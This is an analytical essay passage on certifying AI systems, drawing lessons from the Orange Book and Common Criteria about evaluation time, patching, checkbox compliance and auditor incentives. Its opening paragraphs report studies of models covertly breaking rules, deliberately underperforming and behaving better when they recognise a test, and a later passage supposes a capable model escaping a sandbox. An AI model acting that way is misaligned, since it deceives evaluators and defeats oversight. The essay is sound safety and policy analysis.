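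Test results can mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, using 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Training against such behaviour cut the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, covert actions became rarer if the model believed it was being tested and more common if it did not. They could not rule out that this belief explained part of the improvement.

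By 2026 the problem had begun to affect what outside evaluators would conclude. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, declined to give a formal assessment. Its early tests found no flagrant misalignment, but the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments.

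Three million clean trials may therefore set a bound only for requests that the model classifies as tests, though none of this shows that current models behave badly once testing ends. Evaluators in the 1980s had a similar worry about Trojan horses, which can behave perfectly until triggered. They responded by examining designs and code, but evaluators of a learned model can do much less of this.

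### Substitutes for a proof

Adler and Klaes propose assurance cases, which AI developers usually call safety cases. The developer states a claim, such as that a robot is acceptably safe for its intended use, and breaks it down into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence. The developer must also state any assumptions. If an infrared camera detects workers, for instance, the developer must state the assumption that their body heat shows through whatever they wear, and the factory may then have to restrict clothing. Adler and Klaes argue that under a conventional standard, the reasoning that connects the required measures to safety stays implicit, so it can fail when its assumptions no longer hold.

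A safety case has to state its assumptions, which is an advantage for AI, where assumptions go out of date quickly. For example, a safety case for the version of Mason that runs on customers' own computers would have to include the claim that every customer supplies a working sandbox, and a reviewer could ask for evidence. But a safety case only organises evidence. If the claim that a model won't sabotage its developer rests on tests that the model may have recognised as tests, a clearer argument doesn't make those tests more informative.

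Interpretability could supply some of the missing evidence, because it does not rely on the model's outputs alone. Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with recognising tests to check whether the model would then behave worse, and in some cases it did. However, finding one mechanism does not show that there are no others.

A1's treatment of covert channels suggests a reasonable standard for interpretability evidence. Developers had to search thoroughly for channels, measure the ones they found and justify any they left in place, but they did not have to prove that they had found them all. An evaluator could hold interpretability researchers to the same standard, which would include measuring how much of the model's behaviour their account explains.

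Formal guarantees exist for much simpler networks. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved properties of networks with 300 units each that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Their inputs are quantities such as distance, angle and speed, so an engineer can state exactly which advice would be wrong. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending guarantees to more capable systems by combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that checks the system against both. This may work for a controller in a power station, where physics supplies most of the world model. A general assistant still lacks the specification, and its world model would also have to cover the people who use it.

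Conventional certification of the software around the model has the best record. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof that the C code of seL4, an operating system kernel of about 9,000 lines, matches its specification. This is more than A1 requires, and the developers kept the proof up to date through years of changes. The proof assumes, among other things, that the hardware works correctly. Orrin could build Mason's sandbox on such a kernel and make a strong case that no command reaches an unauthorised address, whatever the model does.

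But SCOMP's trusted programs show the limits of this approach. A sandboxed agent that can't reach anything is safe but nearly useless, so customers let it send email, change code or move files between systems. Safety then depends on the agent's judgement, just as the printing program's safety depended on more than the kernel. A misuse classifier has the same problem. Any learned model that the system relies on to decide what to allow belongs to the trusted computing base, so evaluators again have to rely on testing it.

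### Should the top levels stay empty?

The upper levels are arguably within reach for AI, because A1 was less demanding than it sounds. It accepted informal arguments about the code and required only the verification evidence that state-of-the-art approved tools could provide. A scheme for AI could similarly require the best available combination of safety case, adversarial testing and interpretability, and raise the requirement as methods improve. seL4 is another reason for optimism, since proofs about a kernel's code looked far out of reach in 1982 and researchers later completed them. Defining a level would also give researchers a goal to work toward.

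The Orange Book's drafters considered defining a class above A1 and decided against it. Schaefer recounts that the May 1982 draft had a class A2, "Verified Implementation", which required a machine-checkable demonstration that the code conformed to the specification. The draft named a candidate product for every class from C1 to A1 but none for A2. The drafters removed A2 in 1983, reasoning that they would have to redefine its requirements anyway if the technology became practical, and added a page on what might lie beyond A1. Even so, at least one procurement required an A2 product so that the system would not become obsolete. Other customers insisted on A1 where B1 would have been enough.

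Some buyers want the highest grade regardless of what it means, which is a good reason for caution in awarding it. If a scheme gave its top grade to the best evidence available today, many of them would assume more certainty about a model's behaviour than anyone can yet provide.

The choice need not be the same for every part of a system. A sandbox or an access control mechanism can already meet demands like those of A1, so a scheme has no reason to deny it a high grade. For claims about what the model itself will do, it seems better to leave the level empty, as the drafters did, and publish a description of the evidence that might one day fill it. Developers would lose a marketing label, and a regulator could interpret the empty level, like the asterisks in the Yellow Books, as a sign that some uses need restrictions that no certificate can replace.

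## Evaluation time and changing products

Evaluators need months to examine a product, and developers rarely stop changing it while they wait. By the time the certificate is issued, the vendor may be shipping a different version. Governments have tried several ways to keep certificates for operating systems and firewalls current, with limited success, and AI developers replace their products much faster.

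### What evaluations took in time and money

The security engineer Ross Anderson writes in *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020) that an Orange Book evaluation could take two or three years. In *The Computer Security Evaluation Frequently Answered Questions* (about 1996), the National Computer Security Center, which did the evaluations, expected them to take about a year at classes C2 and B1 and longer at higher classes. That estimate left out the time vendors spent repairing their documents and tests, which earlier evaluations had included. By 1996 a vendor had to finish that work beforehand and pass a readiness review, in which about five evaluators spent 7 to 10 days on the material, usually at the vendor's offices.

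The center charged no fee, but the vendor still had to write documents, train the evaluators, answer their questions and add whatever the product lacked. Richard Smith, in *Trends in Government Endorsed Security Product Evaluations*, counts 242 evaluations completed between 1984 and 1999. He cites one vendor's informal estimate that a B1 evaluation in the mid-1990s cost $2.5 million. The usual estimate for a roughly comparable evaluation under ITSEC or the Common Criteria was $1 million.

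Smith (2013), who had worked on LOCK, reports in *TCSEC* that the system, designed for class A1, took 211,000 hours of labour, or about a hundred person-years. The National Security Agency adopted an email guard built on LOCK, but the guard never completed its A1 evaluation. The software was hard to move to newer hardware, and the agency did not want to pay for the same work again.

Common Criteria evaluations have been cheaper but not reliably faster. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies, found in 2006 that an EAL4 evaluation took 9 to 25 months and cost $150,000 to $350,000. Agencies often found that the certified list lacked the product they needed or had only an older version, according to FCW's *GAO* (2006). According to Patel, evaluations still take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Anderson's estimate is much higher for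 one specialised market. He estimates that a startup selling hardware security modules, which are devices that guard encryption keys, needs several years and several million euros.

### A choice between a patch and a certificate

Suppose three weeks after Halden's firewall receives its certificate, a researcher publishes a flaw in the connection administrators use to manage it. Halden fixes the flaw in two days and releases version 4.3. A ministry that has to use certified products can either install the uncertified 4.3 or keep the certified 4.2 with its publicly known flaw. Patel describes fleets of certified products in which some are "patched out of conformance" and others are "conformant and exposed". The patch is almost always the safer choice, so a rule that requires the certified version makes the ministry less secure.

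Roger Schell, who had won the argument for the Orange Book's single scale, thought this problem was avoidable. At a conference in 2013 he said that a properly evaluated system should never need a security patch, and he and several veterans of the National Security Agency recalled a Multics machine that had run there for 20 years without one. Smith, who was on the same panel, was not persuaded, because he had used Multics systems that did receive fixes and nobody had shown that the unpatched machine stayed secure. His own project also gave him reason for doubt, since ordinary testers in a 90-day study of the email guard had found far more flaws than the formal assurance team. Formal methods find the kinds of flaw that people specify in advance, and much of a practical system is hard to specify that way.

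### Moving a certificate to the next version

The simplest remedy is to evaluate each new version, which vendors often did. According to Smith, an average of 38% of each year's evaluations from 1987 to 1999 were repeats. Digital Equipment Corporation put three versions of one operating system through evaluation between 1994 and 1996. Other repeats were unrelated to product changes, because vendors sometimes needed a second certificate for buyers in another country.

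The National Computer Security Center offered an alternative called the Rating Maintenance Phase (RAMP), which it expected to take far less time than an evaluation. As engineers made each change, an analyst employed by the vendor assessed its effect on security. A government contact worked with the analyst, and a review board then recommended whether the new version should keep the old rating. RAMP assigned the work to people who already understood the product, but the vendor's own employee produced most of the evidence that a change was harmless.

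The Common Criteria has a similar procedure called assurance continuity. The developer writes an analysis of the changes, and the national scheme decides whether they are minor enough for the certificate to carry over. A major change requires a new evaluation. Patel objects that maintenance moves "at scheme speed" while patches have to keep up with attackers.

The EUCC goes further by allowing a vendor to have its patching procedure evaluated together with the product. The vendor can then release certain patches, including fixes for confirmed critical vulnerabilities, without waiting for a new certificate. This removes the worst form of the ministry's dilemma, since the rules no longer favour the vulnerable version. Patel points out that even the newer mechanisms refer to a named version.

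Schemes have also tried to shorten the evaluation itself. In 2005 the US scheme set a goal of 30 to 90 days for products at EAL1. atsec (2013), a testing laboratory, recalled this target when schemes were looking for ways to limit the length of evaluations. A limit is easy to meet if the vendor does more of the work before the evaluation starts, as the readiness reviews of the 1990s had shown. Otherwise the laboratory has to do less. atsec's *Vendor Viewpoints (from a Lab)* (2013) reports that vendors wanted faster evaluations, and observes that lower cost comes from less work and therefore less scrutiny.

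### Anderson's case for updating

Anderson thinks these repairs address the wrong problem. Until about 2010, he argues, engineers knew how to make two kinds of reasonably secure product. Phones and laptops were online, and their makers patched them every month. Cars and medical devices were offline, and their makers relied on exhaustive testing before sale. Manufacturers have since put cars and medical devices online, where attackers can reach them, so these products also need continual patches. Assurance therefore depends increasingly on how long and how diligently the vendor will keep fixing the product.

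He supports this with a calculation about a hypothetical product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who can test for 10,000 hours a year will find about ten bugs in a year. A defender who tests for 100 million hours will find about 100,000, or a tenth of the total. The defender has done ten thousand times as much testing, yet has only a 10% chance of having found any particular bug that the attacker knows, and about one chance in ten billion of having found all ten. More testing before sale therefore helps very little against such an attacker, and much less than watching for attacks and repairing the product quickly.

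The calculation assumes that bugs are independent, but Anderson concedes that real ones often share a cause, so a single improvement to programmers' tools may remove thousands. Updates also add new bugs. He reports that systems typically become more reliable for a while, level off for some years and then deteriorate as the code grows harder to maintain.

His argument fits a lot of AI engineering well. If someone finds a way round the misuse classifier on Mason, Orrin's coding agent, Orrin can retrain the classifier and protect every customer of its hosted service the same day. The argument fits less well when a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer cannot recall the copies. It also fits less well when people might not survive the failures they are supposed to learn from. Road safety improved over decades because investigators studied crashes and regulators forced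 recalls, but nobody would want to find out from a disaster that a model can help make a pathogen. For dangers of that kind, evaluators still have to do most of their work before release.

### How much of a model's service a certificate covers

Suppose a model is in service for L days and its evaluation ends E days after release. If the model does not change, the certificate covers this share of its service:

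coverage = (L − E) / L, or 0 if E is greater than L

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT on 23 April 2026. If the company retires it there on 14 October, the model will have been available for 174 days. If a 21-day evaluation had begun on the day of release, the resulting rating would cover the remaining 153 days, or 88% of the total. A 90-day evaluation would leave 48% covered. The National Computer Security Center expected evaluation for a modest C2 rating to take a year, which in this case would end more than six months after the model was retired.

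The uncovered days are also the first ones, when outsiders have had the least time to find the model's weaknesses.

Evaluators can improve these figures by starting before release. If the evaluation takes D days and starts S days early, then E = D − S, or 0 if that is negative. A 90-day evaluation that starts 60 days early ends 30 days after release and leaves 83% of the service covered. The center also started early. It wanted its readiness review about eight months before a product's release, so a one-year evaluation would end about four months after release. On that timetable, coverage is 89% for an operating system that a vendor sells for three years, but about 30% for a model that serves for 174 days.

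Starting early only helps if the developer doesn't change the system during the evaluation. If Orrin retrains Mason two weeks before release, the evaluators have to work out which of their results still hold. For many models, a year-long evaluation would have to begin before the model exists. The developer could also delay the release until the evaluation ends, which gives full coverage but may give a competitor a lead of months.

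Updates after release reduce coverage even more. Suppose a provider changes the model's instructions or filters every 30 days, and each change takes the service outside the evaluated configuration. An evaluation that ends on day 21 applies to the service for only nine days. If evaluators repeat the whole evaluation after each change, every new configuration runs for 21 days before its evaluation is complete. The table shows the results for a model in service for 174 days.

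| | 21-day evaluation | 90-day evaluation | 365-day evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at release, no updates | 88% | 48% | 0% |
| Starts 60 days before release, no updates | 100% | 83% | 0% |
| Starts at release, update every 30 days, no re-evaluation | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Starts at release, full re-evaluation after every update | 28% | 0% | 0% |

If the first evaluation took 21 days and evaluators could then check each update in three days, coverage would rise from 28% to 79%. For a service that changes every month, a quick and credible way to check changes is therefore worth more than a faster first evaluation.

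Silent updates also hide the problem from customers, who will believe that the certificate applies for 153 days when it applies for nine. These figures do not measure safety, however, because a version the certificate does not cover may be safer than the certified one, as version 4.3 of the H2 was.

### Certificates that lapse

Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. They also want auditors to examine slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, in depth at regular intervals, with an extra review after a new release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover whatever changes fastest, such as the behaviour and settings of the publicly available service.

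At Orrin, this might mean a yearly review of how the company decides to release a model, a fresh evaluation of each new version of Mason, and automated test requests to the service every hour. The hourly tests would quickly show if Mason started to accept requests it had refused the day before. They would be much less useful for finding a weakness that had been there all along, because somebody first has to think of a request that exposes it.

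Automatic lapse can also bring back the choice between a patch and a certificate. If Orrin loses its certificate whenever it changes the misuse classifier, it has a reason to put off repairs. Under the EUCC's approach to urgent fixes, Orrin could install the repair at once and keep its certificate for a short, fixed period while evaluators checked the result.

Patel treats continuous delivery, in which a company ships new builds every week or even every day, as an unsolved problem for the Common Criteria. A certificate that takes months describes a build that the company has long since replaced. Cloud services add a further difficulty, because the vendor runs the only copy and customers have no configuration of their own to check. Patel sees two possible ways forward, neither of which any scheme can yet use:

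- **Certify the process that produces the builds**, and evaluate a sample of them. Anderson gives a reason for caution. He writes that almost all large security breaches happen at firms with certificates under ISO 27001, a standard for managing security, whose auditors have to rely on what the firms tell them.
- **Certify a small, stable core**, and accept that everything around it will change. This would suit Mason's sandbox. But the model would be among the parts that change, and it is what many buyers are most worried about.

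Learned components make both options harder. Patel says it is unclear what to require of a classifier. Each change to the weights also creates a new version, so a certified retraining process would have to include tests that can detect when an update has unintentionally made the model worse.

A more modest proposal would address silent updates. Patel suggests that a certified device should have a command to report whether it is still in its evaluated configuration, as some cryptographic modules already do. A hosted AI service could likewise attach to each answer an identifier for the weights, instructions and filters that produced it. Customers could compare this identifier with the one on the certificate. They would have to trust the provider to report it honestly, but an auditor could catch a false identifier because it is a specific claim.

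### Which changes should count?

Re-evaluating every change is impractical, and relying on version numbers lets the vendor decide what counts as new. The size of a change is also a poor guide. Anderson describes cryptographic software that erases secret keys from memory after use. An improved compiler, the tool that turns source code into a running program, may treat the erasing instructions as useless and remove them. The product then leaks keys even though its source code has not changed.

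Any threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Anderson recounts that Boeing wanted to fit larger engines to its 737. Regulators would have treated a 737 with a redesigned airframe as a new aircraft, which would have taken much longer to certify. Boeing instead mounted the engines further forward and added software to correct the resulting change in handling. The software relied on a single sensor, and two crashes killed 346 people. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which could create a similar temptation.

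It seems better to attach the triggers to the claims in the security target. For each claim, the developer and the evaluator would agree in advance on what it depends on, and a change to any of those things would reopen that claim and leave the others in force. For Mason, the result might look like this:

| Event | What evaluators recheck |
|---|---|
| Orrin changes the standing instructions | The misuse claim |
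| Orrin adds an address to the list that commands may reach | The network claim |
| Orrin patches a hole in the sandbox | The network claim, after customers have the patch |
| Orrin installs new weights below the same capability thresholds | The misuse claim |
| Orrin installs new weights that cross a capability threshold | Every claim |
| Somebody publishes a new way round the classifier | The misuse claim, although Orrin has changed nothing |

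If new weights cross a threshold, even the network claim must be evaluated again. The evaluators' tests of the sandbox were limited by their own skill, and a much more capable model may find an escape they missed.

The last row has a precedent in the insurance industry, whose laboratories certify locks. Tools for opening locks improve while the locks stay the same. According to Anderson, laboratories in some countries, including Germany, have withdrawn certificates as attacks got better, while American laboratories seem reluctant to, perhaps because they fear lawsuits. An AI scheme would need clear authority to withdraw a certificate because attacks have improved.

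Small changes can also add up. If Orrin compares each version of Mason only with the one before, twenty harmless adjustments could produce an agent that behaves very differently from the one the laboratory examined. Evaluators should compare each version with the last one they fully evaluated, and set a date when the certificate expires regardless of what has changed. Under any of these rules, Orrin's engineers will usually be the first to decide whether a change is worth reporting. Evaluators therefore also need access to the changes Orrin classed as minor, and should retest some of them without warning.

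## Certificates that do not show security

A certificate can be current and honestly issued and still be poor evidence that a product is secure. One reason is checkbox compliance, which means meeting the criteria without gaining the security they are meant to indicate. In a review of seven US security regimes by Mitch and colleagues, a cybersecurity expert said that organisations under rigid rules may treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume that completing the required steps has made them secure.

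Suppose a protection profile requires firewalls to log every blocked connection so that administrators can spot attacks. Halden's H2 firewall writes the log, but in a format so cluttered that no customer reads it. The H2 meets the requirement, but its log doesn't help administrators notice attacks.

How much a buyer can learn from a certificate depends on how much more often secure products pass than insecure ones. Suppose half the firewalls on the market are secure, and 90% of the secure ones and 30% of the insecure ones pass. The probability that a certified firewall is secure is then

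(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

If vendors learn to satisfy the criteria without improving their products, so that 80% of insecure firewalls pass, the probability that a certified firewall is secure falls to 53%. A buyer who ignored certificates and picked a firewall at random would have a 50% chance of getting a secure one.

### Were certified products safer?

In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic collected 5,356 public Common Criteria certificates, 1,631 of them still active. Their software compared each product's name, maker and version with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists publicly disclosed flaws. In a hand-checked sample of 100 certificates, 89% of the matches were correct.

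Researchers linked 362 certificates, about 7%, to at least one known vulnerability. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified. The other 41% were already public, although the certified version may have included a fix. The published documents often don't make this clear. The flaws were ordinary, most often memory errors and failures to check input. The eight most common weaknesses in a separate study of open-source projects were all among the fifteen most common in the certified products.

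The 7% figure does not measure how safe the products were. The software could match only 13% of the certificates to any product in the database, so it would have missed many flaws in the rest. Makers of smart cards mostly report flaws through other channels, and the researchers left smart cards out of the rest of their analysis. The software also counted flaws in parts of products outside the evaluation boundary. Above all, the study did not compare certified products with uncertified ones.

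The researchers used a rank correlation to test whether products that went through more demanding evaluations did better than other certified products. The correlation is −1 if a higher level always goes with fewer or milder vulnerabilities and 0 if there is no such pattern. The researchers counted only vulnerabilities that became public while the certificate was valid.

| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
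|---|---|---|
| Overall EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Search for weaknesses (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Flaw remediation | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Products with a higher EAL had hardly any fewer vulnerabilities, but their vulnerabilities were somewhat less severe. Janovsky and colleagues call the correlation with severity strong, though many statisticians would call coefficients of this size weak to moderate. The correlation is evidence that deeper evaluation does some good, but simpler products may be both easier to certify at a high level and less prone to severe vulnerabilities, which could also explain it.

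The positive figures for flaw remediation suggest another difficulty, though the researchers tested only for negative correlations and so did not establish a positive one. A vendor with a good procedure for handling reports may well publish more of its flaws, and a count of disclosed flaws would then partly measure how open the vendor is about them.

Independent researchers began to demonstrate security problems in commercial products in the late 1990s, and Lipner writes that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others". His source is a 2008 conference talk, not a controlled comparison.

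### Flaws in certified chips and payment terminals

ROCA, disclosed in 2017, was a flaw in how a software library on Infineon's security chips generated encryption keys. It allowed an attacker to work out a private key from the matching public key. According to Patel, evaluators had certified affected chips at levels meant to indicate resistance to highly capable attackers. But finding the flaw took sophisticated cryptanalysis, and no certification scheme can require a test for a flaw that nobody has discovered. ROCA is therefore better evidence that an honest evaluation can miss flaws than that certification is a box-ticking exercise.

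The certificates also did little to help trace the flaw. In June 2017 an Austrian health-service provider's incident report went to every EU member state and named two affected products, but Estonia's identity card used a different certified chip with the same faulty library. The Estonian government did not learn of the problem until early September, shortly before municipal elections in which people could vote online with the card. Janovsky and colleagues later linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 others that referred to those 16, though a reference does not prove that a product was affected.

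Many products can depend on one component. Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of trust*, identified a dozen certified components on which at least 10% of all certified products rely. Many AI products likewise run on a few models, so a scheme that certified products one by one would need a public record of which model each product uses.

A product can also fail when it misuses a sound component. One certified smart card leaked information about its keys through the time it took to sign messages. It used a certified library with two sets of functions, one fast and one protected against attackers who take physical measurements of the chip. The library's security target described the difference, but the card's developers probably used the fast set by mistake.

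The payment terminals are a clearer case of evaluation failing at its own task. Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson defeated certified terminals on which customers enter their PINs. As Patel recounts, the attack on one device tapped an internal data line with improvised equipment that cost almost nothing. The attack needed no new mathematics, but the evaluators had not thought of anything so cheap. The people who relied on the device could not find out what the evaluators had tried, because the certification report was withheld from them.

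### What the evaluations did achieve

In 2014 the US scheme stated that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost. The statement carries some weight because the scheme succeeded the National Computer Security Center and had reason to defend such evaluations. But it was a judgement about value for money, and the evaluations may still have achieved something.

The best case for the certificates is class C2, which required individual logins, access controls and an audit trail. Lipner counts 12 completed C2 evaluations by 1990 and 20 more by 1998, some of them repeats. The government promoted the class with the slogan "C2 by '92". Most vendors submitted their standard operating systems instead of building special versions for the government, so ordinary customers received the same controls, which are now common.

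Lipner doubts that evaluation deserves the credit for these features, since vendors might have added them anyway. The evidence from the first evaluations is mixed, because the competitor to IBM's RACF already cleared reused storage, while IBM had resisted doing so. Lipner also considers it an open question whether the evaluators' particular interpretations were worth the cost.

The lawyer Stewart Baker reaches a similarly mixed verdict in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a 2025 paper for Microsoft on what this history means for AI. He writes that setting standards and testing against them is still the closest thing to an answer, but "at best a partial success". He attributes its failures partly to politics and policy, which may also help explain how AI safety standards succeed or fail.

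### The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory

A vendor wants a certificate soon and at a predictable price, and it can usually choose among several accredited laboratories. Much of the evaluation is prescribed, but the search for unknown vulnerabilities depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. A laboratory that searches longer delays the vendor and may find vulnerabilities that are expensive to fix, and the vendor can choose another laboratory next time. The product's buyers who would benefit from a longer search are not party to the contract.

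This matters even when evaluators are honest. In the earlier example, 30% of insecure firewalls passed. If vendors could try three laboratories in turn, and the verdicts were independent, 66% of insecure firewalls (1 − 0.7³) would pass at least once, along with nearly all the secure ones. The probability that a certified firewall is secure would fall from 75% to 60%. Few vendors would pay for three full evaluations, but choosing the laboratory with the most lenient reputation has a similar effect at no extra cost.

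Buyers may not object to certificates that do not show security. Anderson argues in *Assurance and Sustainability* that third-party evaluation ended up as a liability shield, particularly in government and banking. An official who bought a certified product has a defence if the product fails, even if the evaluation was shallow.

Even so, a paid assessor is better than none. Mitch and colleagues describe how the US Department of Defense at first let contractors attest to their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. In 2019, auditors checked a sample of contractors and found that they had not consistently put the required controls in place. Some lacked multifactor authentication. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win work. Similarly, when the government began to audit health care organisations without waiting for complaints, it found that many had no basic safeguards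 for electronic health records.

AI developers have more leverage over auditors than firewall vendors have over laboratories. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so an auditor that loses one of them as a client loses a large part of its market. The developer also controls access to the model, and an outsider can do little useful work without it. The AEF-1 standard bans fees that depend on the result, which prevents the crudest abuse, but an auditor on a fixed fee may still be lenient in the hope of winning next year's contract.

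### Documents written for the evaluator

Under the Orange Book, vendors began writing documents only for evaluators, and they continued to do so under the Common Criteria. Patel reports that outside consultants often write the security targets and guidance, and that firms have specialised in this work for over two decades. Consultants learn which wording satisfies a laboratory. The instructions for configuring a product as it was evaluated are often in a separate supplement, and administrators can run a certified product for years without learning that the supplement exists.

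Some updates to a product's certificate change only the documentation. Janovsky and colleagues studied 25 maintenance updates to the certificates of products with known vulnerabilities. In one case the vendor revised the guidance to keep a vulnerable feature switched off, which suggests that the feature remained in the product. Several other updates rested on the claim that a flaw lay outside the evaluation boundary, and the reasoning was left in a confidential report.

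Government reviewers can depend on paperwork too. According to Anderson, the US Food and Drug Administration allows about half a day of engineering time for each medical device, and its engineers do not receive the device. He and his colleagues, by contrast, had two person-weeks to help evaluate a burglar alarm for small shops and houses. He shows two infusion pumps, apparently of the same model, that use different keys to raise the dose. Anyone holding both pumps would notice the danger, but a reviewer who sees only documents could easily miss it.

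The equivalent in AI is a safety policy written to make an audit easy to pass. Suppose Orrin's policy forbids it to release Mason unless the misuse classifier stops at least 95% of malicious requests. Before an audit, Orrin replaces this requirement with a promise that a senior committee will carefully consider the classifier's performance. An auditor can confirm from the minutes that the committee met, however few malicious requests the classifier stops. The change makes the audit easier to pass, but Orrin's customers learn less from the result.

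Any audit of a company against its own policy, including the yearly check on whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, tempts the company to make its commitments vague. A vague commitment doesn't prove bad faith, since a fixed number can become obsolete or measure the wrong thing. But if a company removes a number, an auditor should ask what evidence would now lead it to delay a release. If nobody can answer, the auditor has no real commitment to check.

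### Criteria that reward what is easy to check

Some requirements are much easier to test than others. Patel gives the example of a network device that accepts encrypted connections as a server and starts them as a client. Testing the server role is routine because the evaluator's own computer starts each connection. To test the client role, the evaluator has to make the device start the connection with the right settings, which many products do not allow. Other requirements concern what happens after a fault, such as the failure of a random-number source, and the evaluator may need a modified version of the product to cause the fault. The certificate records the same pass for all of these requirements, however limited the testing was.

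The search for weaknesses has a similar bias. Under the US profiles, evaluators look for known vulnerabilities in public sources and then try attacks that someone with basic skills and equipment could carry out. They search by component name, so they can miss a well-known flaw in an outdated library if nobody has told them the product contains that library.

Automated checks can also create false confidence. Mitch and colleagues cite tests of the tools that scan businesses for compliance with the payment-card industry's security standard. Some tools did not reliably detect known vulnerabilities, and businesses with significant unresolved weaknesses sometimes received certificates.

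Physical security has had the same problem for longer. Anderson writes that in 2000 a laboratory might have required a high-security lock to resist picking for ten minutes, but had no requirement that it resist bumping, another way of opening locks. By 2010 better tools had made bumping a major threat. A manufacturer that designed only for the test would have had no reason to protect its locks against bumping.

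The easiest way to measure an AI system is with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that software can score. Evaluators can easily count how often a model refuses plainly malicious requests, but they have a much harder time finding out whether it would help a patient attacker who splits a project into innocent-looking pieces. A developer that chooses its own benchmarks can also make a system look better without changing it.

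Suppose Mason's classifier stops 90% of malicious requests on average, but its score varies from one benchmark to another with a standard deviation of three percentage points. Orrin tries 20 benchmarks and publishes the best result. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 20 will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean:

90 + 1.87 × 3 ≈ 95.6%

Orrin could therefore truthfully publish a score above its 95% target for a classifier that falls well short of that target. Training on questions like those in the benchmark would raise the score further, and a model that recognises the test may behave better during the test than in use.

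### Which remedies address which causes?

The most direct way to stop companies from choosing favorable benchmarks is to let auditors choose the tests, as AEF-1 does. Orrin cannot pick the best of 20 results if the auditor selects the benchmarks and reports every score. To keep products comparable, a scheme could combine a small common set of tests with new ones for each audit. But an auditor that wants to keep a client can choose easy tests, so payment can still influence the results.

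Payment reform has to start with changing who appoints the auditor. If a public body assigned auditors to developers, developers could still pay for the audits but could no longer reward leniency with another contract. Insurers could also pay for audits. The American insurance industry set up a joint testing laboratory in 1894 out of alarm at the fire risk from electric light bulbs. Anderson thinks incentives at such laboratories are somewhat aligned with safety because insurers bear much of the cost of fires and burglaries, but he notes that in practice the laboratories earn much of their income from testing fees. AI insurers would also need to be liable for enough of the harm to have a reason to prevent it.

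The Orange Book shows that changing who pays evaluators can do little on its own. Its evaluators did not depend on vendors' fees, but vendors still wrote documents solely for the evaluators, and the criteria still favoured features that fit a checklist.

A developer and its auditor could help readers judge how far to trust an audit by publishing the fee, the time allowed, the access granted, the parts excluded and who could veto publication. The developer should also have to list every audit it commissioned, including those it abandoned, since otherwise nobody would know that two auditors had refused before a third agreed. Readers could then see when an audit was shallow, although disclosure would not make it more thorough. Janovsky and colleagues want Common Criteria schemes to go further and publish at least some tests and results, so that others can repeat them. For AI, auditors would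 have to withhold tests that could help someone build a weapon, and keep others secret until they had finished using them.

Policies written to be passed need a different remedy, because even an independent, well-paid auditor may be checking a policy that promises little of substance. One option is to set the outcome and let each company decide how to reach it. Mitch and colleagues describe 18 standards of this kind for American chemical plants, covering aims such as preventing theft and controlling access. A rule requiring a perimeter fence would make little sense for a laboratory on an open university campus, where locks on particular buildings may work better. But auditors then have to judge whether each company's plan is good enough, which brings back the disputes over interpretation that vendors had with the Orange Book teams. AI auditors could at least test the outcome directly where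 possible, and ask engineers for their ordinary working records instead of documents prepared for the audit.

All these remedies could be in place without anyone knowing whether certified AI systems were safer. Mitch and colleagues could not say which regimes produced the best security, because too little information about companies' security performance is public. An AI scheme could collect this evidence from its first day by recording serious failures in both certified and uncertified systems, along with the exact version involved. After a few years, its managers could check whether systems certified at higher levels had fewer or milder failures, and drop the requirements that made no difference.

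## Demand for certificates and oversight of evaluators

A scheme can compare certified systems with uncertified ones only if enough developers submit their systems. Under the Orange Book, most vendors submitted theirs because the government was a customer, and few went beyond the lower classes. US lawmakers have begun to create demand for AI audits, but nobody yet supervises the auditors closely.

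### The expected climb to the higher classes

The National Computer Security Center expected vendors to start by getting their existing products evaluated at C2, then add mandatory access control to reach B1, and then build the B2 to A1 systems it cared about most. According to Lipner, its staff informally called B1 "training wheels" for mandatory access control. The staff assumed that customers would buy the better systems once vendors offered them.

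Lipner's yearly figures for 1984 to 1998 add up as follows:

| Class | Completed evaluations |
|---|---|
| C1 | 1 |
| C2 | 32 |
| B1 | 28 |
| B2 | 6 |
| B3 | 5 |
| A1 | 4 |
| Total | 76 |

These totals include repeat evaluations, and Lipner warns that this makes the growth of B1 look more significant than it was. Only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or above.

Vendors avoided the higher classes mainly because few customers wanted them. In 1990 Digital Equipment cancelled the last high-security evaluation by a major vendor because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, an operating system for personal computers, but then stopped selling it and gave it to Trusted Information Systems, a consulting firm. The firm's founder, Steve Walker, was the official who had steered the Defense Department towards evaluating commercial products.

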